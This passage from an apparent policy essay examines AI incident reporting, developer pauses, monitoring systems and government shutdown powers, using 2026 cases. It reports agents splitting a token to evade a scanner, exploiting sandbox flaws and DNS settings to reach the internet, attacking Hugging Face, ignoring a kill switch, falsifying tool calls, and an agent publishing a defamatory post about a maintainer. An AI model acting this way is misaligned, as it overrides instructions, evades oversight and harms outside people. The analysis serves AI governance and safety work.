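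Wei and Heim also explain that one system rarely serves both learning and punishment, because people who made mistakes will avoid reporting them if a report can lead to a fine. They suggest separate systems, one for learning from incidents and another for the public to report suspected wrongdoing. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) proposes a confidential voluntary hub, possibly managed by NIST, which would serve the first purpose.

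The subject of a report will be harder to conceal in AI than in aviation. A report about an airliner that nearly landed on the wrong runway could concern any of thousands of crews. Only a handful of companies could have trained an unreleased model capable of attacking several clusters in a day, so removing the company's name would not hide its identity for long. Developers would therefore have to rely on legal limits on how others use a report.

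### Duties to monitor and whistleblower channels

Unlike safe harbors, a duty to monitor addresses the advantage developers gain by monitoring less. Moran's bill sets no minimum level of monitoring, so a developer that reviews few logs has less to report and breaks no rule. OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 would reduce this advantage by requiring monitoring during training and evaluation. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would ask NIST to develop ways to track and monitor agents, according to WLRN. Such guidance would help mainly if a law later made it compulsory.

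A monitoring duty should also require each developer to publish how many sessions it reviewed and what share of planted test cases its monitor caught. In the example of the two developers, dividing 18 reports by a catch rate of 90 percent gives 20 events, and dividing 4 by 20 percent also gives 20, so the apparent difference in safety disappears. The accuracy of this correction depends on how closely the test cases resemble real misbehavior, which a monitor may catch less easily.

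Another option is for someone other than the developer to file the report. Under a draft bill from Anthropic, an independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. The developer could pay the evaluator if this did not affect the evaluator's independence. An evaluator has less reason than the developer to hide bad news about a model, though it may still want the developer to hire it again. The threshold is high, at more than 50 people killed or injured or $1 billion in damage, so the message board would not have qualified.

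Employees can report problems that their company does not disclose. Senator Coons's office (2025) describes a bill that would protect current and former AI workers who disclose a violation of law or a failure to respond to a substantial danger. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, back pay, and damages. Nondisclosure and severance agreements now discourage many AI workers from speaking to the government.

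A whistleblower law would raise the chance that a concealed incident comes to light, but it depends on an employee being alarmed. The OpenAI staff who advised on June 27 that there was no need to stop the run did not think there was much to warn about, so a whistleblower channel would have worked only if a colleague had disagreed with them. Such a channel also works better alongside a mandatory reporting law, because an employee can then point to a missed deadline, which is easier to prove than a substantial danger.

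### Cost, floods of reports and leaked secrets

Companies can fairly object that reports take time from the engineers trying to contain an incident. Arnold and Llerena answer that a short notice takes little time and that companies can send the details after resolving the incident. This is true of the notice but not of the independent investigations that GovAI wants. The outside researchers at OpenAI needed six days on site and still did not examine why training had produced the behavior. A regulator would have to save such investigations for a few cases each year.

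Officials could miss serious reports if they receive too many minor ones. Moran's first category has no minimum severity, so a failed attempt to get around a minor restriction would count. If a popular agent runs 10 million sessions a month and one in 10,000 contains such an attempt, its developer would have to file 1,000 reports a month. At two hours per report, reviewing them would take about twelve full-time officials for that one product. The bill requires Commerce to avoid undue reporting burdens, and Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies combine and anonymize reports. A monthly count would be enough for minor blocked attempts, and only the gravest acts would need individual reports. Officials would lose some detail, but they would be unlikely to read 1,000 separate reports a month.

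The objection about secrets is harder to answer completely. A useful report may describe an unpatched software flaw or reveal how a company trains its models. Moran's bill would exempt reports from public-records laws and preserve trade-secret protection, but it would also let Commerce share them with other agencies, and each additional copy increases the risk of a leak. Developers could withhold the details of an exploit until an investigator asked for them.

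Keeping incidents secret may leave other developers unaware that they are making the same mistake. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports timely notification to "the right sets of actors". Some of the largest developers already have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, unauthorized access to models and dangerous capabilities, which suggests that competitors can exchange sensitive facts when they are willing. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it is unclear how they have carried out the agreement or how much they use it. Arnold and Llerena would let the government warn vulnerable companies directly, so that a firm running the same package server as OpenAI could fix it without learning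 anything about OpenAI's models.

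## What happens after a trigger: pauses, investigations and shutdown powers

A report of dangerous behavior protects people only if someone acts on it. The possible responses, roughly from mildest to most severe, are closer monitoring, reduced permissions, a pause, an outside investigation, and an official order to shut the model down. More severe responses generally burden the developer more or give it less say in the outcome.

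The accounting firm, for example, could suspend its invoice agent and restart it the next day, but if a regulator ordered the product off the market, the firm could not use it again until the regulator agreed.

At each level of response, it matters who decides to act, whether they promised the response in advance, and what must happen before it ends. AI laboratories used most of these levels in 2026, but they rarely settled all three points before an incident.

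### A model that OpenAI withdrew and brought back

The most complete published example concerns the long-running internal model that split a login token in two to get it past a scanner. OpenAI also ran this model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit work on GitHub. Its test environment was supposed to block outside access, so the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then submitted its work. Earlier models had given up when blocked.

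OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record entries cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. Pausing the model behind the submission could prevent further leaks, but it couldn't undo this one.

After several such incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. The company turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions better during long sessions, added the monitor that reviews whole sessions, and made it easier for users to inspect the model's work. It restored limited access after replaying earlier failures with the new safeguards. By July 20, 2026, staff had been using the model again for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention.

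OpenAI made every decision itself, and it mentions neither a rule requiring the pause nor a release condition set beforehand. The replay was a sensible test, but OpenAI also graded it. The failures it rated as low-severity included unsuccessful attempts to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason.

### The pauses of August and September

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

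OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

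Another pause, which overlapped with this one, involved Astra, a forthcoming OpenAI model that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had done so well in internal tests that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety policy. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Its policy required it to slow development until the safeguards were ready, but it told the White House about the delay voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

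On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Part of the evidence came from a test modeled on the July attack, in which OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI did not publish the number of tests, so outsiders cannot use the 3/n rule to work out how often Astra might still misbehave. Astra may also behave differently in situations that do not resemble the July attack.

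The next escape came on September 20, about three weeks after the large run restarted. According to an account of a policy statement by OpenAI, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet by exploiting a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI had written in August that one compromised job or service should not be enough to give an agent unauthorized internet access. After the escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days.

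During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the research environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's findings that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on October 1. It concluded that the tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could find a harder one.

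The public learned these details on October 23, three weeks after training had resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also barred internet access during training. METR and Redwood Research had just published a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal system. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

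In late September, OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). It did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Shelving the release kept the model from customers, but it does not by itself stop employees from using the model, and several of the year's incidents began inside the company.

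### A rule for the first half hour

The August announcement also included OpenAI's clearest behavior-based trigger. In a new monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it writes each token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, available reasoning and whole sequence of work. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

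The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On June 27, responders found that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. Under the new rule, they would have needed a convincing reason to let it continue if the monitor had classified the messages as a critical violation.

OpenAI later shortened the final step. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, a system OpenAI announced on November 9. Each research job receives an identification number, and whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. Once someone decides to stop a job, it stops receiving output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request.

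The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem or decide what to do. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting concerning activity. With another 30 minutes for review and the 35 seconds, the total would be just over an hour. That would be much faster than the response on July 19, when responders took five and a half hours after an alarm to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. It would also be much shorter than the nearly thirteen hours that agents needed to gain administrator access across Hugging Face's clusters.

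Stopping the model's output is more reliable than asking an agent to stop. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a "kill switch" and got around several fail-safes before someone stopped it manually. With Control Room, the agent doesn't have to cooperate, because it can't plan further without the model's output. However, ordinary programs it has already installed elsewhere can keep running.

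Supporting the half-hour rule also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much as the model activity being monitored. The rule is only an internal policy, so an employee who ignored the deadline would not be breaking any law. It also does not specify who may restart a paused activity or what evidence they would need.

### What the written policies promised

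OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases the company's main duties on measured capability. A model that reaches the High level must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level must also have them during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies these levels to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

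OpenAI's framework placed self-replication and monitor evasion in "research categories" called autonomous replication and undermining safeguards, for which the company was still developing threat models and tests. These categories had no High or Critical level. An agent that copied itself to an outside server would therefore not have triggered the framework's strongest requirements unless it also reached one of those levels in a category that had them, such as cybersecurity.

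OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California and EU law, contains an incident procedure. Staff assess how serious an event is, notify the right teams, investigate its root cause, contain it "if necessary," and decide whether the law requires a report. The procedure does not commit OpenAI to a pause. The framework also describes three levels of loss-of-control risk, which OpenAI calls exploratory, but these measure what a model can do. The middle level, for example, includes a model that can reliably avoid detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning.

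An incident can still lead to a promised response indirectly, because OpenAI uses incident investigations as evidence when it assesses a model's risk. Several safety experts thought this should have happened in July. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), they believed the attack on Hugging Face showed Critical capability, the level at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it had better controls.

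Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws and build working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish given only a broad goal. The attack on one company does not establish the first condition. It comes closer to meeting the second, since nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or explained how to do it, but people could disagree about whether the company was a hardened target and the methods were novel. OpenAI evidently didn't think the threshold had been met, because Astra was the first model it designated as Critical.

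The table compares OpenAI's pauses with what it had promised.

| Pause | What started it | Promised in advance? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model, before July 20 | Agents evading restrictions | No specific promise | Repairs and a replay of earlier failures |
| Research and training, after the July attack | Intrusion into Hugging Face | Only a general promise | New security and monitoring requirements |
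| Parts of Astra's development, August 7 | Measured cyber capability | Yes | OpenAI's judgment that the safeguards were sufficient |
| Training and evaluation, September 20 | Escape to the internet | Only a general promise | Repairs after attempted break-outs |

OpenAI's general promise in the table is to slow or stop development whenever it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. OpenAI says it acted on this promise after the attack, and it did pause. But the promise sets no deadline and lets OpenAI decide what is unacceptable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, makes a similar complaint about the capability rules. It argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the rules generally don't specify how confident OpenAI must be in its safeguards.

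Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic then dropped that commitment, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition depends on competitors' progress, which has little to do with whether Anthropic's own model is safe.

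OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment, but it does not appear to have published a replacement by the end of November. It did adopt a framework on September 16 for disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain," according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes safeguards that include isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Control Room also requires every research job that uses agents to have an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is acceptably safe.

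The newest proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic again tie safety requirements to a model's capabilities. On November 30, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, starting with proof that they can monitor the system adequately. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for blocking models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. These rules could prevent some incidents, but they would not specify what a company must do when a model below the threshold escapes from a test.

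### Anthropic's pauses and the promise of embedded evaluators

Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks during the summer, according to its August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026). A month before that post, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests.

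Anthropic's next delay did not follow an incident. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. He considers six weeks substantial because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

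Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a software developer, objects that outsiders saw neither the original schedule nor the actual starting date. Anthropic also decides when its preparations are good enough. The post adds that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. This disclosure makes it more likely that Anthropic moved the date, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the security work justified the delay or whether six weeks will be enough.

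Embedded evaluators could fill this gap. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Amodei now wants the law to require evaluators with "employee-like access." These evaluators could see whether a training run had stopped and read the evidence for restarting it.

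Anthropic let METR researchers review internal data and interview staff, and the researchers estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A review at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research found flaws that the company still had to fix. Both cases suggest that outsiders with enough access can find useful information, but access does not include the authority to stop a run.

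### California's suit against OpenAI

Public officials can investigate without an invitation, but they may start with little information. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI after the July attack. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, although OpenAI had never intended to release the internal model behind most of the attack. In October, the EU's AI Office used its own powers to request information from OpenAI and Anthropic.

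California went furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI, and sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that the state wants the court to make OpenAI change its business practices and pay civil penalties.

The suit claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by endangering others and misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. It also claims that unsafe testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm or danger that affects a considerable number of people. Both kinds of claim predate SB 53, which the suit does not rely on. The attack probably did not meet that law's definition of a critical safety incident.

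The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's own chronology supports part of this claim, because its staff had noticed warning signs in May and June. It is harder to show that OpenAI should have foreseen an attack on another company, because an agent that escapes from a test might just look up an answer online.

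CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these were the company's own reports, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as minor as an agent opening a website it should not have used. Bonta also says that OpenAI has not given enough detail about dozens of them, which makes it difficult for others to judge how serious they were.

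OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. It also pointed to its technical reports, stronger safeguards and new system for identifying misaligned behavior, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI is right that other developers have had similar incidents, and its disclosures after July were unusually extensive. Neither point addresses the allegation that it had earlier misled the public about its safeguards, which the court will have to decide.

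The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI organizations named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the penalties would.

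A lawsuit is too slow to contain an agent. California sued more than four months after the attack began. Lawsuits are better suited to finding out what a company knew and changing how it works in future. They could also discourage companies from being candid, since California is now using OpenAI's own reports against it.

### Powers to order a shutdown

Even without a law written for the purpose, the federal government has already caused a company to shut off two models for everyone. In June, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan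 bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

The government could act quickly, but export controls were a poor fit because they govern who receives a technology. The order formally restricted foreigners, although anyone could have exploited the weakness behind it. A flaw that outsiders had found in the safeguards prompted the order, rather than an agent acting without permission.

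Three proposals would create AI-specific powers: the AI Kill Switch Act and the Frontier Act, which members of Congress introduced in July, and Anthropic's draft bill.

| Proposal | What would start the power | Who decides | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | Department of Homeland Security | No prior court approval reported |
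| Frontier Act | A company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary of Commerce | No prior court approval reported |
| Anthropic's draft | A risk of more than 50 people killed or injured, or $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, on evidence from the Commerce Department | The judge must approve a halt |

Companies can usually challenge a federal agency's order in court, so a court could still review an order issued without prior approval.

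The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to a behavior-based trigger, because an agent's escape from control could trigger it before the agent harmed anyone. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers. The government could order a company to shut down a model or otherwise limit it. Companies could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a working shutdown mechanism and up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

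WLRN reports that under the Frontier Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development, and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. "Imminent catastrophic risk" is a high standard, and officials would have struggled to argue in May that agents leaving notes on an internal server met it.

Anthropic's draft restricts the government the most. It covers risks from biological weapons, AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control. After the outside evaluator reports an imminent event, Commerce would have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington. No other federal agency could order a halt, which would conflict with the role the AI Kill Switch Act gives Homeland Security.

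Requiring a judge protects a company from an official who acts on weak evidence or for political reasons, but it takes time. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so an evaluator who used the full 72 hours allowed for a report would have filed after the attack ended. Tom's Hardware also describes the power as one to block a model's release. If the final text is that narrow, the power would not have covered the internal research model that carried out most of the attack.

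One way to combine speed with review would be to let an agency order a short suspension on its own authority, with the order expiring unless a judge renewed it. Three days might be enough to preserve the evidence and stop an agent from spreading. If the officials were wrong, the company would lose some work, but the officials could not keep a model offline for months without defending the decision to a judge.

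### Discretion or commitment

One argument for discretion is that little is known about these incidents. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that premature rules can be badly designed and obstruct progress, but that mature research could take decades. He favors early if-then commitments that companies try out and revise, much as they release an imperfect product and improve it. Companies would have reason to promise very little if they could never change their first set of rules.

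OpenAI's response in August shows why flexibility helps. Its staff reviewed research jobs individually and moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first. A rule that stopped all model use after any escape would also have stopped some of the research needed to prevent another. No one could have known in advance how long the repairs would take.

Discretion works less well when the person deciding bears only part of the risk. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, L the loss if the run continues and the alarm is real, and C the cost of a pause. A pause is worthwhile when

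p × L > C

Suppose a pause costs $200,000 and an attack would cause $20 million in losses, of which the developer would bear $2 million and outsiders the rest. Counting everyone's losses, a pause makes sense if the chance of an attack is above 1 percent, but counting only the developer's, the chance must be above 10 percent. At 5 percent, a developer that considers only its own costs will keep going, although the outsiders would want it to stop.

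Competition adds to this difference, because a developer that pauses may lose ground to others. A rule that applies to every developer reduces that disadvantage, while one company's pledge increases it. Anthropic's February revision shows how easily a company can withdraw such a pledge when it works against the company's interests. Companies do sometimes restrain themselves voluntarily. In his generally critical commentary *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but adds that at other times it does not.

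Advance commitments can also be too rigid or give developers a reason to monitor less. These objections are much stronger against a months-long shutdown than against a half-hour pause, so the short pause should be automatic and mandatory, with a named person responsible for it and a deadline for deciding what to do next. The developer or regulator can then judge how far the pause should extend and which safety work may continue.

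Restarting needs a firmer rule than it has had so far. The developer could write down its release condition before seeing the test results and have an outside evaluator confirm that the condition has been met. For example, it might require 3,000 independent, fully monitored test runs without an escape. By the 3/n rule, that would put the escape rate below about one in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, at least under test conditions. A single escape would mean another repair and a new set of runs.

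## Agents that the rules do not reach

OpenAI could pause its agents because it was running them, and California could sue the company because it was clear whose agents they were. Many other agents use small models, run on private computers, or combine parts from several suppliers. A behavior-based trigger should suit these agents better than a compute threshold, but in practice it can fail for three reasons.

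A coverage gap exists when no law requires the developer to report, a monitoring gap when nobody is watching the agent, and an attribution gap when nobody can establish which model, developer and operator were behind an act. Each gap needs its own remedy. Dropping the compute requirement from California's reporting duty would close part of the coverage gap, but it would not help with an agent whose owner never reads its logs. Even if the owner did read them, that would not help a victim find out who the owner is.

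The proposed federal laws would leave much of the coverage gap open. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the Frontier Act would require incident reports only from developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold California uses. Moran's bill could cover smaller models if the Commerce Department chose to include them. Both bills put the duty to report on developers, who are often poorly placed to do it. When a company publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own computer, where the company can't see its inputs or outputs.

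### The Toronto worm

In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed what a skilled attacker might do with such a model by building a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, and using a publicly available AI model to direct it. The university's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* says this was probably the first demonstration that such a model can direct a worm that adapts its strategy to each machine.

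The researchers, led by Nicolas Papernot, tested the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines. The model ran locally, without any commercial AI service. The worm gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines, or 70 percent of the network, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Build Self-Replicating AI* (2026). TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* gives 73.8 percent after seven days, which seems to exclude machines the worm never targeted.

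The result is easy to overstate. The preprint *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) was still under peer review when the researchers released it. Trevor Horwitz, a security executive quoted by TechTarget, points out that real corporate networks are harder to spread through than a laboratory network because they are messy and contain security tools. The researchers also designed the worm to spread, so the study shows what a model can do for an attacker, not what an agent might do unprompted. The OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Adaptive AI-Powered Computer Worm Threat* (2026) records no harm outside the laboratory.

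Still, the study shows that the capability no longer requires the most advanced models. Gary McGraw, who heads a machine-learning security nonprofit, told Fortune that smaller open-weight models are now good enough to run a worm (*A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares*, 2026).

A worm like this would probably expose all three gaps at once. The law might not cover the model's developer, who couldn't see what the worm was doing anyway. The person who released it would know, but would be unlikely to report it. The rule also has to specify whose authorization matters. The attacker has authorized every copy, so self-replication should count as unauthorized whenever the owner of the receiving machine has not agreed to it. Even with that definition, the worm's victims would have to be the first to report it.

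### The memo on reporting beyond frontier models

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, use the Toronto study to argue that New York's RAISE Act covers too little. They wrote the memo for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab and published a summary on October 12. They consider the study more concerning than the summer's escapes from test environments. The Toronto worm is better evidence of how many people could misuse an agent, but OpenAI's agents attacked a real company without being told to, which is better evidence of how agents behave.

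Matias and Zhang's most convincing argument is that incident reporting should extend along the whole supply chain, from the company that trains a model to those that build and run agents with it, because developers of open-weight models can't observe most incidents. The argument rests on how open weights work, so it would hold even if every state lowered its compute threshold.

Matias and Zhang also want to replace compute with criteria based on an agent's autonomy, tools and setting when deciding which systems a law should cover. Gomez and colleagues considered autonomy and setting for their escalation framework but rejected both. They found that autonomy alone did not justify escalation, and that none of the fields they compared uses setting for a first assessment. But they were sorting incidents that had already happened, and the criteria are better suited to choosing systems in advance.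 For example, a law could cover any agent that can spend money or publish text without a person's approval. An operator can check whether an agent can do either without knowing how the model was trained.

Matias and Zhang also claim that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that no reliable method exists to minimize the problem. The falsified tool calls in OpenAI's transcripts support the claim about testers but not the one about investigators.

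The last two arguments are about making reports usable. No agreed standards exist for reporting an AI incident or analyzing it afterwards, so two companies could describe the same event in ways that nobody can compare. Because the RAISE Act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, Matias and Zhang want New York to build systems that make reporting cheaper and to set strict rules on conflicts of interest. On November 14, Matias (2026), a specialist in the subject, asked on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment, so a victim is unlikely to know where to send a report.

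### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

As an example, Matias linked to the case of the coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer, Scott Shambaugh. Shambaugh is a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a graph-drawing tool downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, he closed a code change submitted by the agent, called MJ Rathbun, because the project requires a person who understands the change to be involved.

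The agent responded by researching Shambaugh and publishing a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included some invented details. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that no central actor could shut such agents down, because they use a mix of commercial and open models and people run them with free software on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

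Gomez and colleagues listed the operator and the model as unidentified, but someone had already claimed responsibility. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

Shambaugh published the operator's account in a follow-up post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* (2026). The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent asked about comments from other people, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack post or reading it before it appeared. Afterwards the operator told the agent to "act more professional", and the agent kept running for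 six more days.

The agent's personality file contained instructions to hold strong opinions, not to back down, and not to be offensive. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people normally use to get around a model's safeguards.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the post on its own, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The agent was active for 59 hours without a break and published long, researched posts faster than a person could have written them, which supports the first explanation. The case for it is weaker because nobody can verify the operator's story and the only available activity logs are from GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The estimate is Shambaugh's own judgment, and he was the target of the post, but he sets out the evidence on each side in unusual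 detail.

More evidence is unlikely to appear. The operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and the rented server, leaving its internal structure "unrecoverable", according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* The operator is still anonymous, as far as is publicly known, and in July the AI Incident Database's *Scott Shambaugh* page still reported that nobody had identified the operator or the model. Because the operator confessed anonymously, an authority has nobody to question or send an order to.

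The operator also switched between models from several companies, so none of them saw everything the agent did. One company might have received a request to summarize a programmer's public work and another a request to draft an opinion piece, neither of which would look alarming alone. Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers could share anonymized data to find patterns across companies, but the companies would first need some way to tell that the requests came from the same agent. Even then, the rules would not have covered the incident, because California's definition of a critical safety incident does not cover an insulting blog post, whichever company made the model.

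### The European route for smaller models

The European Commission can designate a model below the EU's compute threshold as posing systemic risk, and its developer must then report serious incidents under Article 55. The criteria for designation in the AI Act as adopted in 2024 include a model's training compute, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. Matias and Zhang want New York to consider similar criteria.

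A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt the Commission to act. Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect one of two things:

- a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the Union;
- a model meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51.

The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a point of contact at the developer. The Commission may then use its investigative powers after informing the board of national representatives. The panel needs only a reasoned suspicion, so it could act on an agent's observed behavior, or on a laboratory study like Toronto's, before anyone has been harmed. Article 90 is therefore something like a pre-harm trigger, although the panel is not required to use it.

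The route is new. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported in June that the Commission had appointed the panel's 60 members for two-year terms, and EU AI Act's *Article 90* gives August 2, 2026 as the date the alert power took effect. It is unclear whether the panel has sent any qualified alert since then, or whether the Commission has designated any model below the threshold. The panel's advice in October preceded the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but those companies' leading models almost certainly exceed the European threshold, so the episode is little guide to how the route would work for a small model.

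Designation could close the coverage gap for a particular model but would do much less about the other two gaps. The developer of a designated open-weight model still can't see what happens on other people's computers or recall copies already downloaded. Designation also applies to models rather than to agents. MJ Rathbun's operator used several models, so a panel that knew only the agent's name would not have known which developer to contact.

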